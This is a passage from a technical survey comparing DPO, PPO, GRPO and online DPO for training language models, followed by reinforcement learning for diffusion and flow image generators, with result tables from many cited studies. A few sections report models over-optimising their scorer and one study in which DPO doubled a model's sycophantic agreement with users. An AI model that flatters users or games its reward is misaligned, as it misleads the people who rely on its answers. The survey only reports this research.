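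The remaining explanation is that explicit reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. The experiments confirmed that they do, but these models were also the most accurate on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, followed by an implicit reward without a reference model and then DPO's implicit reward. The ranking was the same when the researchers used the models to choose the best of many sampled summaries. Explicit reward models may therefore do better on unfamiliar responses because they learn the preferences better.

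### The generation–verification hypothesis

Swamy and colleagues propose that RLHF has an advantage when judging an output is easier than producing a good one. In such tasks, a simple reward can have a complicated best policy. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions, the reward model will tend to learn a simple reward that fits the pairs. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches all the policies the network can represent.

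Judging these summaries does not seem to need a large network. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one brought no clear improvement.

The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will disappear when judging is no easier than writing. In the first of two tests of this prediction, Swamy and colleagues reduced the summaries to two words, so that the policy had little to plan. Training with a reward model then improved the DPO policy's win rate by only about 1 percentage point.

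They then replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written summary. A model can judge summaries by this measure only if it can predict the human summary, in which case it can also generate it. Training with a reward model brought no improvement here, while another pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but each has another possible explanation. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so the preference pairs cover a larger share of them, leaving fewer unseen outputs to which DPO can shift probability. With ROUGE-L, the reward model was given only the post, which doesn't determine the exact wording of the human summary, so the model's scores may have been too inaccurate to help.

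The constant gap across dataset sizes is harder to interpret. If DPO's only problem were too few pairs, the gap should eventually close, and under the hypothesis it would close with unlimited data. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the dataset was too small to reach that point. A limit on the policy's capacity would also produce a gap that persists with more data.

### How accurate is the implicit reward?

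An implicit reward can fit its training pairs well and still misrank new ones. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared explicit and implicit rewards trained on three preference datasets, using two Gemma models and a Mistral model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on new pairs from the same dataset, and in more than 90% of those on pairs from other datasets. There, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and at most 7% lower.

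This difference also appeared in the trained policies. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO, then ran two more rounds of DPO on the model's own responses, labelled using one of the two rewards. They measured the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

| Source of labels | After first DPO | After one more round | After two more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
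| Explicit reward model | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| DPO's implicit reward | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute one explanation for the gap, which is that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the same network must both judge responses and generate good ones. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the policy's chance of a correct answer rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model finds a correct answer once in 10¹² attempts, the trained policy still almost never finds one.

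They demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. After they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, its implicit reward distinguished valid from invalid routes on new graphs with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward. The same policy generated no valid routes.

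The result rules out the idea that DPO must learn to produce correct answers before it can recognise them. It is weaker evidence against Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis, which concerns how many pairs are needed to find a good policy, because the theorem shows that a policy with an accurate implicit reward exists but does not limit how much data is needed to learn it.

Razin, Lin and colleagues attribute the accuracy gap to wording instead. In a simplified model where training changes only the vectors for individual output tokens, training with DPO on a preference for "Yes" over "No" changes the vectors for those two tokens but not those for "Sure" and "Nope". "Sure" and "Nope" therefore still have equal implicit rewards. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole response, so if the network represents "Sure" and "Yes" in similar ways, raising the score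 for one also raises the score for the other.

With longer responses, the effect can reverse the ranking. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement. Both rewards ranked the original responses perfectly. The explicit reward also ranked paraphrases perfectly, but the implicit reward ranked them correctly only about 2% of the time.

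The gap was smaller in realistic tests. Razin, Lin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. The explicit reward was usually more accurate on new responses from the same dataset and on versions that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated. On mathematics and programming questions, the implicit reward did about as well or better. But Lin and colleagues found that the implicit reward did worse when they trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news, so a change of subject does not have a consistent effect.

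These results suggest that DPO benefits from examples that express the same preference in many ways. A reward model can get some of that variety from the language model's existing knowledge of which phrases have similar meanings.

### More pairs and better pairs

Adding pairs does not help much if they repeat the same information. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) used DPO to improve a model that continues sonnets, and scored the model's output by its character overlap with the original poems.

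| Preference pairs | Source of prompts | Gain over supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | Same sonnets as in fine-tuning | +0.19 |
| 65 | New sonnets | +0.28 |
| 325 | The same 65 prompts, with several rejected versions each | 0 |

The scores were all close to 42, so even the largest gain was under 1%. Using five times as many pairs without adding prompts did not improve the score. The experiment provides little evidence about larger models, but it shows that the number of pairs can be a misleading measure of a dataset's size.

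Extra pairs can also strengthen an unwanted behaviour. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) describes using increasing numbers of pairs to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist misleading arguments. The rate at which the model abandoned correct answers levelled off after a modest number of pairs, but further pairs kept making it less likely to change a wrong answer when the user validly corrected it.

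Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) report in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* that the quality of the preferred responses matters more to DPO than to PPO. They trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on two datasets, using a larger reward model instead of human judges. In the better dataset, each preferred response was the best of 16 samples, while in the mixed dataset, half were only the better of two. DPO did worse on the mixed data, while PPO performed about equally well on both.

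They attribute this to the way DPO raises the probability of preferred responses. If the preferred response is only the better of two poor ones, DPO may make it more likely and good responses outside the pair less likely. It does less harm to lower the probability of a good response that lost to a better one, since the model usually has other good responses.

Their remedy uses a reward model to discard pairs during training. Before each pass over the data, the current policy writes a response to every prompt. If the reward model scores this new response above the preferred response in the dataset, the program drops that pair. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, this filtering made DPO on the mixed data about as good as DPO on the better data.

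Morimura and colleagues then tried a more realistic mixture, in which a quarter of the responses came from Anthropic's dialogue datasets and a 2.8-billion-parameter model generated the rest. They used GPT-4o to compare the trained models' answers with the starting model's.

| Dataset | DPO win rate | Filtered DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 54.3% | 62.8% |
| Harmlessness | 89.1% | 94.4% |

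The reward model and the policy were trained on the same pairs, so filtering required no additional labels. DPO did better with fewer pairs because filtering with the reward model removed those that were no longer useful. This result, like the summarisation experiments, suggests that a reward model can extract information from a dataset that DPO alone does not use.

### Difficult pairs and wrong labels

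Close comparisons need many more labels than easy ones. The table shows roughly how many independent labels one pair needs for the better response's expected share of the labels to be two standard errors above 50%. It gives the number needed if all the labels are recorded correctly, and if a random 10% or 25% of them are reversed.

| Judges who prefer the better response | Correct labels | 10% reversed | 25% reversed |
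|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3 | 7 | 24 |
| 73% | 15 | 26 | 72 |
| 55% | 400 | 620 | 1,600 |

Reversing a quarter of the labels halves the majority's observed margin, so at least four times as many labels are needed. This calculation applies equally to DPO and reward models. In practice, both methods combine evidence from many prompts, so they do not need hundreds of labels for any one pair. But near-ties and careless labels still make a dataset less informative than its size suggests.

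Easy pairs have a drawback too, because their responses may differ in ways unrelated to quality. *DCRM* (2025) distinguishes datasets in which one model wrote both responses from those in which two different people or models wrote them. In the second kind, the model being trained may learn to recognise the writer's style instead of what makes an answer good.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines an extreme version of this approach. Two models write all the responses, and the response from the model with more parameters is always labelled as preferred. The labels cost almost nothing, but some will be wrong because the larger model does not always write the better answer. The runs process 1,000 batches of 128 pairs, far more than most developers could afford to have people label.

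Developers can also select or reorder the pairs they have. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes methods that use an external reward model to remove doubtful pairs, or that order pairs into a curriculum by GPT-4's scores, a reward model's scores or the probability of the responses. Such methods rely on another model's judgements, so a small dataset that performs well after selection may depend on much more preference data than its size suggests. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares the composition of five common DPO datasets sample by sample.

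### What raises or lowers the number needed

A separate reward model is easiest to justify when outputs are long, early tokens constrain what can follow, and a fairly simple rule separates good outputs from bad ones. It is also easier to justify when a preference applies across many wordings, especially if the dataset contains only a few of them.

DPO needs fewer pairs when outputs are short, or when the aim is a limited change towards behaviour the starting model already shows some of the time. It also needs fewer when the preferred responses are better than the policy's own and the prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. Label noise, near-ties and repeated prompts raise the number of pairs needed for both DPO and PPO, so they are reasons to improve the dataset before choosing a method.

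No formula gives the required number of pairs in advance, but a developer can estimate whether more would help. For example, they can train a DPO policy and an explicit reward model on a quarter, a half and all of the available pairs, then test both on new prompts and paraphrased responses. If the policy's accuracy is still rising and remains below the reward model's, the policy has probably not learned all it could from the existing pairs. If both have levelled off, more pairs of the same kind are unlikely to help much.

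## Online DPO and measured comparisons on language models

A reward model can filter an existing dataset for DPO, or it can label new responses that the policy generates during training, which is called online DPO. Online DPO and PPO learn from the same kind of data, so differences between their results are more likely to come from the losses.

### The training loop

In each round of online DPO, the current policy generates several responses to every prompt in a batch. A reward model, a language model acting as a judge, or a program that checks answers then ranks the responses to each prompt. The training program pairs a high-ranked response with a low-ranked one and updates the policy with the ordinary DPO loss. The updated policy generates the responses for the next round.

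The copy of the policy that generates responses can be older than the one being trained. Lanchantin and colleagues use s for the number of training steps between updates to this copy. Training is fully online when s = 1, offline when the copy is never updated, and semi-online in between. With s = 100, the responses for a hundred steps all come from the same copy, so many machines can generate them in parallel without waiting for the trainer.

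Online DPO brings back the reward model and the sampling loop of two-stage RLHF, but it still needs no value network. It also brings back the risk of over-optimising the scorer. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) therefore uses one language model to label the pairs and a different one to evaluate the trained policy.

### Fresh samples and external scorers

Online DPO differs from basic DPO in where the responses and their labels come from. A developer can change either source without changing the other.

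| Method | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Basic DPO | Fixed dataset, often from other models | Fixed dataset |
| Offline DPO with a scorer | Written once by the starting model | External scorer |
| DPO on fresh samples without an external scorer | Written by the policy as it learns | The policy's own implicit reward |
| Online DPO | Written by the policy as it learns | External scorer |

*OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent trained using offline DPO with a scorer. The fine-tuned starting model attempts each task several times, and the two best and two worst attempts form four pairs. The developers used about 21,000 of these pairs in a single offline run to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning.

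Fresh samples help with responses that a fixed dataset leaves out. If the "mostly C" policy from the earlier example generated its own pairs, 18% of them would pair C with a better response. C's implicit reward would exceed B's by about 3.1, so a pair in which B was preferred would have almost the full weight in the gradient and would bring C's probability back down.

The scorer has a separate effect on the results, as Lin and colleagues' extra rounds of DPO showed. A reward model trained on the original pairs adds no information about human preferences, but many developers use one that someone else trained on far more data. Part of the improvement over basic DPO then comes from the extra judgements in that data.

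### How sampling changes the gradient

The equivalence between DPO and reward learning also holds online if optimisation is exact and the models match. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) shows that, under these conditions, online DPO produces the same sequence of policies as a loop that refits a reward to all the comparisons so far and computes the best policy for it. Real training takes small steps instead of optimising exactly, so the direction of each step also matters.

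For two responses to one prompt, let Δ be the true reward gap, r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), and let Δ̂ be the gap in the policy's implicit reward, u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂). If both responses come from the current policy, the gradient of the KL-regularised objective J is

∇J = ½ E[(Δ − Δ̂)(∇log π(y₁ | x) − ∇log π(y₂ | x))].

With Bradley–Terry labels, a step that lowers the DPO loss on the same pairs follows

−∇L_DPO = β E[(σ(Δ) − σ(Δ̂))(∇log π(y₁ | x) − ∇log π(y₂ | x))].

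Apart from a constant, the only difference is that DPO passes each gap through the logistic function before subtracting. In the three-response example at β = 1, the first DPO step on pairs drawn from the policy is −0.023, +0.115 and −0.092 for the logits of A, B and C. The policy gradient calculated earlier was −0.05, +0.27 and −0.22, so the DPO step is less than half as long but points in almost exactly the same direction.

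The match gets worse as training continues. The difference σ(Δ) − σ(Δ̂) is roughly (Δ − Δ̂) times the slope of the logistic function at Δ̂, and that slope falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to 0.045 at a gap of 3. DPO therefore gives too little weight to pairs that the policy already separates widely. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, correct this by sampling those pairs more often, in proportion to one over the slope:

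1/σ′(Δ̂) = 2 + exp(Δ̂) + exp(−Δ̂).

This sum leads to a mixture of two sampling rules. Some pairs contain two ordinary samples from the policy. Other pairs contain one response from each of two altered policies,

π⁺ ∝ π exp(u) and π⁻ ∝ π exp(−u),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The policy π⁺ exaggerates what training has changed so far, and π⁻ partly undoes it. In practice, PILAF uses each rule half the time and builds the altered policies token by token. If h and h₀ are a token's logits under the policy and the reference model, π⁺ uses (1 + β)h − βh₀ and π⁻ uses (1 − β)h + βh₀. For a token whose logit has risen from 2 to 3, these come to 3.1 and 2.9 at β = 0.1.

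Feng and colleagues prove that with the exact version of this sampler, which also weights the prompts,

∇L_DPO = −c ∇J + error,

where c is a positive number. They bound the size of the error by a constant times

(1 + e^(2R)) E[(Δ − Δ̂)²],

where no reward, true or implicit, is larger than R in size. The bound is loose when rewards are large, since raising R from 1 to 5 multiplies the factor in front by about 2,600. It is also loose when the implicit reward fits the true one badly. The effect on single pairs is easy to calculate.

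| True gap Δ | Implicit gap Δ̂ | Weight in ∇J | Weight in DPO with the exact sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 3 | −3 | −10 |

At an implicit gap of 0, the DPO weight is at most 2, because a preference probability cannot exceed 1. This explains why online DPO stayed at the reference model in Shi and colleagues' example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0. With β = 1, the restricted policy gains by favouring one of the good responses only if their reward exceeds the bad one's by more than 3. In DPO's updates, the reward gap of 12 counts as only 2, which is too small to move the policy.

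Feng and colleagues tested the practical sampler on the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1, after fine-tuning it on preferred responses from Anthropic's dialogue data. In place of human judges, they used an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B, and gave it only two responses at a time. The table gives the results of fully online training at β = 0.1.

| Source of each pair | Reward | KL divergence | Objective |
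|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary samples | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight by implicit reward | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
| PILAF | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

PILAF needs the same number of labels as ordinary sampling but about 1.5 times as much computation to generate the responses. Its main benefit here was a lower divergence at nearly the same reward. In a slower version, where the policy generated a new dataset only once per pass, PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training. The same model labelled the pairs and scored the results, so the experiment shows better optimisation of that model's reward but does not test whether people would prefer the responses.

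### GRPO with two samples per prompt

GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt, so it looks much like online DPO. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) call it "secretly DPO" in *It Takes Two*. Their claim concerns rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, without the KL penalty.

Suppose m of the G responses in a group are correct. Let g⁺ be the average of ∇log π over the correct responses and g⁻ the average over the wrong ones. Without clipping, and treating each response as a whole, the GRPO gradient is

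(√(m(G − m)) / G) (g⁺ − g⁻),

as *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) also derives. The update makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, as a DPO update on the same responses would. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) keeps the clipping and still obtains a sum over all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

With two responses per prompt, the formula gives ½(g⁺ − g⁻) if exactly one is correct, and zero otherwise. Online DPO would use the same pairs, those with one correct and one incorrect response. Wu and colleagues describe both methods as minimising a contrastive loss, which they define as any loss whose gradient raises the likelihood of positive examples and lowers that of negative ones. This definition allows any weights, so both objectives can satisfy it without being equal.

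DPO gives a pair less weight once the policy has learned it, whereas two-sample GRPO gives every mixed pair a weight of ½ and does not use the reference model. If the model is correct with probability p, a mixed pair occurs with probability 2p(1 − p), and the average update is exactly ∇p, the gradient of the model's accuracy. Two-sample GRPO is therefore plain reward maximisation, with the gradient estimated from pairs.

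*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) proves that GRPO is not equivalent to DPO in general. Its counterexample has four responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. The advantages of the best two differ by 2.0 when they are the only responses in the group, but by only about 0.9 when all four are included. In DPO, a pair's margin does not depend on which other responses the policy generated. This does not contradict Wu and colleagues, who claim only that the gradients have the same form.

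Wu and colleagues compared GRPO using groups of two responses with GRPO using groups of 16, on three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Groups of two reached 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16 on mathematics, with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. The size of the loss varied. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on one dataset scored 77.4% on the MATH-500 test with either group size, but on problems from the AMC 2023 competition it scored 64.8% with groups of two and 69.7% with groups of 16. The experiments show that GRPO can work with small groups, but they did not include a DPO baseline, so they do not test the link with DPO directly.

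### Offline, semi-online and online training compared

Lanchantin and colleagues made that comparison by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two kinds of task, mathematics and general requests. The mathematics problems came from the NuminaMath dataset, and a program checked the answers. The general requests were 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, and the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses. For DPO, they paired a random correct answer with a random wrong one in mathematics, and the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one for general requests.

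The offline baseline also learned from the model's own responses, but the starting model wrote them before training began. The same scorer labelled the responses for both methods, so the gap between offline and online DPO comes from how recent the responses were.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath test | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2% |
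| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3% |

The mathematics and chat columns come from separately trained models. GPT-4 Turbo judged AlpacaEval 2, with an adjustment for length, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard. Fresh samples improved results greatly, especially in chat, where online DPO scored 30 points higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The choice between online DPO and GRPO mattered much less: they were level on mathematics, online DPO led on AlpacaEval 2, and GRPO led on Arena-Hard.

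Responses did not have to come from the latest version of the model. On MATH-500, semi-online DPO with s = 100 did as well as fully online DPO, scoring 58.9%. In chat, where 32 steps covered the whole set of prompts, s = 100 was too unstable to use.

The runs used the same prompts, scorers and learning rate, but some other settings differed. DPO used a β of 0.1 for mathematics and 0.01 for chat, while GRPO used 0.001 for both. In mathematics, the semi-online and online DPO runs also replaced the reference model with newer copies of the policy during training, but offline DPO and GRPO kept the original. Some of online DPO's gain over offline DPO in mathematics may therefore come from a weaker constraint to stay close to the starting model. The chat runs kept a fixed reference model and used one β for all versions of DPO, so they better isolate the effect of fresh samples.

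Online DPO used a moving reference model for stability. Without it, training on mathematics drifted towards very short answers, and reward on validation problems fell. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model's shorter answers were more likely to be correct early in training, so training on the preference pairs favoured brevity. In chat, the reward model favoured long answers, and responses grew longer. To account for this, the researchers chose checkpoints using a reward adjusted for length.

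They also tried to close the remaining gap in how the methods use data, which is that GRPO learns from every response in a group while DPO keeps only two. Averaging the DPO loss over all pairs of correct and wrong answers made no substantial difference, and neither did adding the GRPO loss to it. Going from four to eight responses per prompt raised GRPO's score on MATH-500 from 55.7% to 58.1%, not much more than the noise, and using 12 responses brought no further gain.

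Lanchantin and colleagues restricted only GRPO to fully online training, because they found no clear theory for using it on older responses. Yao et al. have since offered one in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, and they recommend regularising the updates and choosing the training data more actively. Semi-online training may therefore not be an advantage unique to DPO.

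### Other controlled comparisons

The Lanchantin study did not include PPO, but *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 16 other methods at Google, in more than 3,500 training runs. All the runs started from 2-billion-parameter Gemma models and trained on Reddit summaries or Anthropic's dialogue data. The methods used the same reward models, and the version of DPO tested was online. Each method had the same tuning budget, with three values each for the learning rate, the KL weight and one setting specific to that method.

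DPO, IPO and GRPO were among the best methods, along with a simple policy gradient with a baseline and a method that imitates the best of several samples, but PPO was not. This is the most evenly matched evidence against PPO, though the equal budget may have put it at a disadvantage. PPO has more settings than the others, including several for its value network, so a search over three of them could easily miss a good combination. The win rates came from a 7-billion-parameter judge that was right about 70% of the time, and from only 200 prompts, so sampling noise alone gives a standard error of about 3.5 points.

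Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared offline DPO with an online GRPO variant on Qwen 2.5 models, using the same code and GSM8K school mathematics problems for both.

| Model and test | Supervised fine-tuning | Offline DPO | GRPO variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | 34.0% | 34.0% | 32.5% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | 54.4% | 49.1% | 58.0% |
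| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH | 27.0% | 26.5% | 26.6% |

The GRPO variant's lead of 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters disappeared on the harder MATH problems, which the models had not trained on. Li suggests that much of the difference on GSM8K reflects how reliably the models put their answers in the required format. Every method used the same learning rate, which may have suited some methods better than others. The GRPO variant had no KL penalty and took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning.

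Li considers the gap partly at odds with Wu and colleagues' claim that GRPO is a form of DPO. But Li used offline DPO, and training on fresh samples could account for most of the difference. Lanchantin and colleagues found a gap of similar size between offline and online DPO on some tests, and almost none between online DPO and GRPO in mathematics. Li ran no reinforcement learning on the larger models, so it is unclear whether the lead would hold for them.

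Li also trained 20 variants of the DPO loss with five random seeds each. None was significantly better than the original after correction for multiple tests. Changing the loss seems to matter less than changing where the responses come from.

Smaller tests within papers on other subjects found only slight differences. In *AgentArk* (2026), PPO and GRPO trained with the same reward model, which scored intermediate steps, and their accuracies differed by at most 0.7 points. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent followed plans from a language model. It succeeded 21% of the time when the planner was trained with DPO and 18% with GRPO. It left 166 instructions unsolved with DPO and 175 with GRPO, which is too close to favour either method.

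### Why earlier studies favoured PPO

PPO outperformed DPO in Xu and colleagues' 2024 experiments. Both methods learned from the same preference datasets, but PPO used much more computation because it sampled new responses throughout training, which DPO mostly did not. The researchers also put particular effort into tuning PPO.

The Tülu 2.5 experiments of the same year also compared online PPO with offline DPO on the same preference data. According to Spangher and colleagues, PPO was slightly ahead on several benchmarks, and larger reward models and synthetic data improved the results, but the search over training settings was limited. Both studies therefore measured the combined effect of a different loss, fresh samples and a separate reward model. They are good evidence that the full PPO procedure can outperform basic DPO, but weak evidence about how the two losses compare.

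### DPO and reinforcement learning in one recipe

Developers of open models often use both methods, one after the other. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of models, describes three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The DPO stage is offline and, for the reasoning models, uses 200,000 prompts. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters generated the preferred response to each prompt, and one with 0.6 billion parameters generated the rejected response.

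The Olmo team found that, after a certain point in supervised fine-tuning, further supervised fine-tuning on the larger Qwen model's answers made their model worse. Using DPO to train on the same kind of answers paired with much weaker ones improved it. The team attributes this to the difference in quality between the two responses, which can provide useful information even when the better response is no longer worth imitating. They also found that DPO had to stop early to work well, so they tuned the dataset size along with the learning rate.

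Reinforcement learning then used about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, programming, instruction following and general chat. Programs checked the answers where they could, and a language model scored the rest. The algorithm was a version of GRPO without the KL penalty or division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The team reports that dropping the penalty allowed freer updates without causing over-optimisation or instability.

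The recipe does not depend on the two methods being equivalent. DPO keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model while it learns from other models' answers. The reinforcement learning stage starts from the resulting policy and raises the reward without that constraint. The stages also learn from different judgements, since DPO's labels depend only on which model wrote each response, while most of the later rewards depend on whether the policy's own answer is right.

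Habits a model learns during DPO can persist through later reinforcement learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks how often a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users after each training stage. The rate more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The model's DPO data included 125,000 pairs from a large and a small Qwen model and another 125,000 that a GPT model judged. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the large-and-small pairs alone.

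## The two objectives in image and video generators

PPO and DPO both use the probability that the policy assigns to an output. For text, this is the product of the token probabilities, but most image and video generators don't provide this probability for a finished image or video. Developers have to use substitutes, which make the two methods less closely related.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

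A diffusion model starts with an image of pure random noise and removes a little of the noise at each of T steps, until a clean picture remains. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, describe how the model learns to do this. The training program takes a real image z₀ and mixes in Gaussian noise ε:

z_t = √α_t z₀ + √(1 − α_t) ε,

where α_t falls from almost 1 at step 1 to almost 0 at step T. The network sees z_t, the step number and the caption, and makes a prediction ε̂(z_t) of the noise. Training minimises the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(z_t)‖². To generate an image for a prompt x, the model draws z_T from pure noise. It then draws each z_{t−1} from a normal distribution centred on a slightly cleaner version of z_t.

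The probability of a single step is as easy to compute as that of a token. But a finished response contains all its tokens, whereas a finished image does not show the noisy images that led to it. Many different paths can end in the same picture, so its probability is an integral over all of them:

π(z₀ | x) = ∫ p(z_T) π(z_{T−1} | z_T, x) … π(z₀ | z₁, x) dz₁ … dz_T.

The integral covers every possible value of every intermediate image, which is far too much to compute. Without it, developers cannot calculate the KL penalty or DPO's implicit reward for a finished image.

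Autoregressive image generators avoid the problem because they represent an image as a sequence of tokens and predict the tokens one at a time. PPO and DPO therefore apply to them as they do to text.

### Treating each denoising step as an action

Two methods from 2023, DDPO (Black and colleagues) and DPOK (Fan and colleagues), treat denoising as a series of decisions. At each step, the policy receives the prompt x and the current noisy image z_t, and its action is the next, slightly cleaner image z_{t−1}. Only the finished image receives a reward. PPO's clipped objective uses the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities of an action. These probabilities come directly from π(z_{t−1} | z_t, x), so this part of PPO doesn't need the probability of the finished image.

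The KL penalty is harder to carry over. According to Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, DDPO leaves it out and so maximises reward alone. DPOK penalises the divergence between the whole denoising paths of the policy and the reference model, which is

KL(paths) = KL(images) + average KL between the paths that lead to the same image.

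The last term is never negative, so the path penalty is at least as large as the one in the KL-regularised objective.

The path penalty can also change which policy is best, because fine-tuning does not change how the starting noise is drawn. Suppose two starting noises are equally likely, and the reference model makes a good image 90% of the time from one and 10% of the time from the other. Good images have a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0. At β = 1, the best policy under the original penalty makes good images 73% of the time. Under the path penalty, the best policy raises the rates from 90% to 96% and from 10% to 23%, an average of only 60%. This bias disappears if the sampler adds enough randomness along the way that the starting noise no longer affects the result.

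Anil and colleagues found DDPO ineffective on the image generator Stable Diffusion 2. Their reward was VQAScore, an automated measure of how well a picture matches its prompt. On the benchmark whose prompts they trained on, the average score was 66.9 out of 100 before training and 65.7 after DDPO. Adding a KL penalty and comparing images within each prompt did not significantly improve the results.

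Fine-tuning the model on the ten best of every 100 samples gave better results, raising the score to 70.5. The gain may partly reflect VQAScore's biases, since VQAScore both selected the training images and graded the results. This approach never needs the probability of an image. Keeping each of the reference model's images with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is the image's reward and r_max is the highest possible reward, produces images that follow the best policy exactly. Keeping a fixed share of the top images instead gives the best policy for a transformed version of the reward.

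### Flow models and added randomness

Many recent image and video generators are flow models. They mix an image z₀ with noise z₁ along a straight line,

z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t z₁,

and a network learns the velocity z₁ − z₀, the direction from the image to the noise. Generation follows this velocity backwards from t = 1 to t = 0. Each step is deterministic, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. Reinforcement learning then has little to explore, and the probability ratio for a step becomes expensive to compute.

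Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved both problems by adding randomness to each step. In the notation of *Neighbor GRPO* (2025),

random step = deterministic step − (σ²/2t) × predicted noise + σ × fresh noise,

where σ sets how much noise the step adds. The correction in the middle keeps the distribution of images at every noise level the same as before, at least when the steps are small. As *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) explains, the original sampler is random only in its starting noise, while the converted one is also random along the path. Each step is now a draw from a normal distribution, so GRPO can use it as an action. The same conversion would work for PPO.

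The KL penalty for a step also becomes simple. It is proportional to

(1/a + a/2)² ‖v − v_ref‖²,

where v and v_ref are the velocities that the policy and the reference model predict, and a is the noise level chosen by the developer. The first factor is 3.2 at a = 0.7 and 101 at a = 0.1. The same change in the model therefore costs about 32 times as much at the lower noise level, even though the reference model produces the same distribution of images at both. In the KL-regularised objective for finished images, the price would not depend on how the developer samples.

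Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in this way. They used 10 denoising steps during training instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. For one task, the reward came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check the number, colour and position of objects. For another, a program compared the lettering in the picture with the text in the prompt. DeQA, an automated measure of image quality, was not part of the reward.

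| Training | Task accuracy | DeQA quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% objects, 59% lettering | 4.07 |
| Objects, without KL penalty | 95% | 2.77 |
| Objects, with KL penalty | 95% | 4.01 |
| Lettering, without KL penalty | 93% | 3.66 |
| Lettering, with KL penalty | 92% | 4.06 |

With the penalty, the policy reached about the same accuracy but kept its image quality, although training took longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty does more than stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues had found the opposite for language models.

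In a third task the reward was PickScore, a model trained on human comparisons of images. Without the penalty, quality scores did not fall, but the images converged on a single style, and different starting noises gave almost identical images. Liu and colleagues suggest that the scores did not fall because PickScore overlaps with the measures they used to test quality. An average quality score also does not measure variety.

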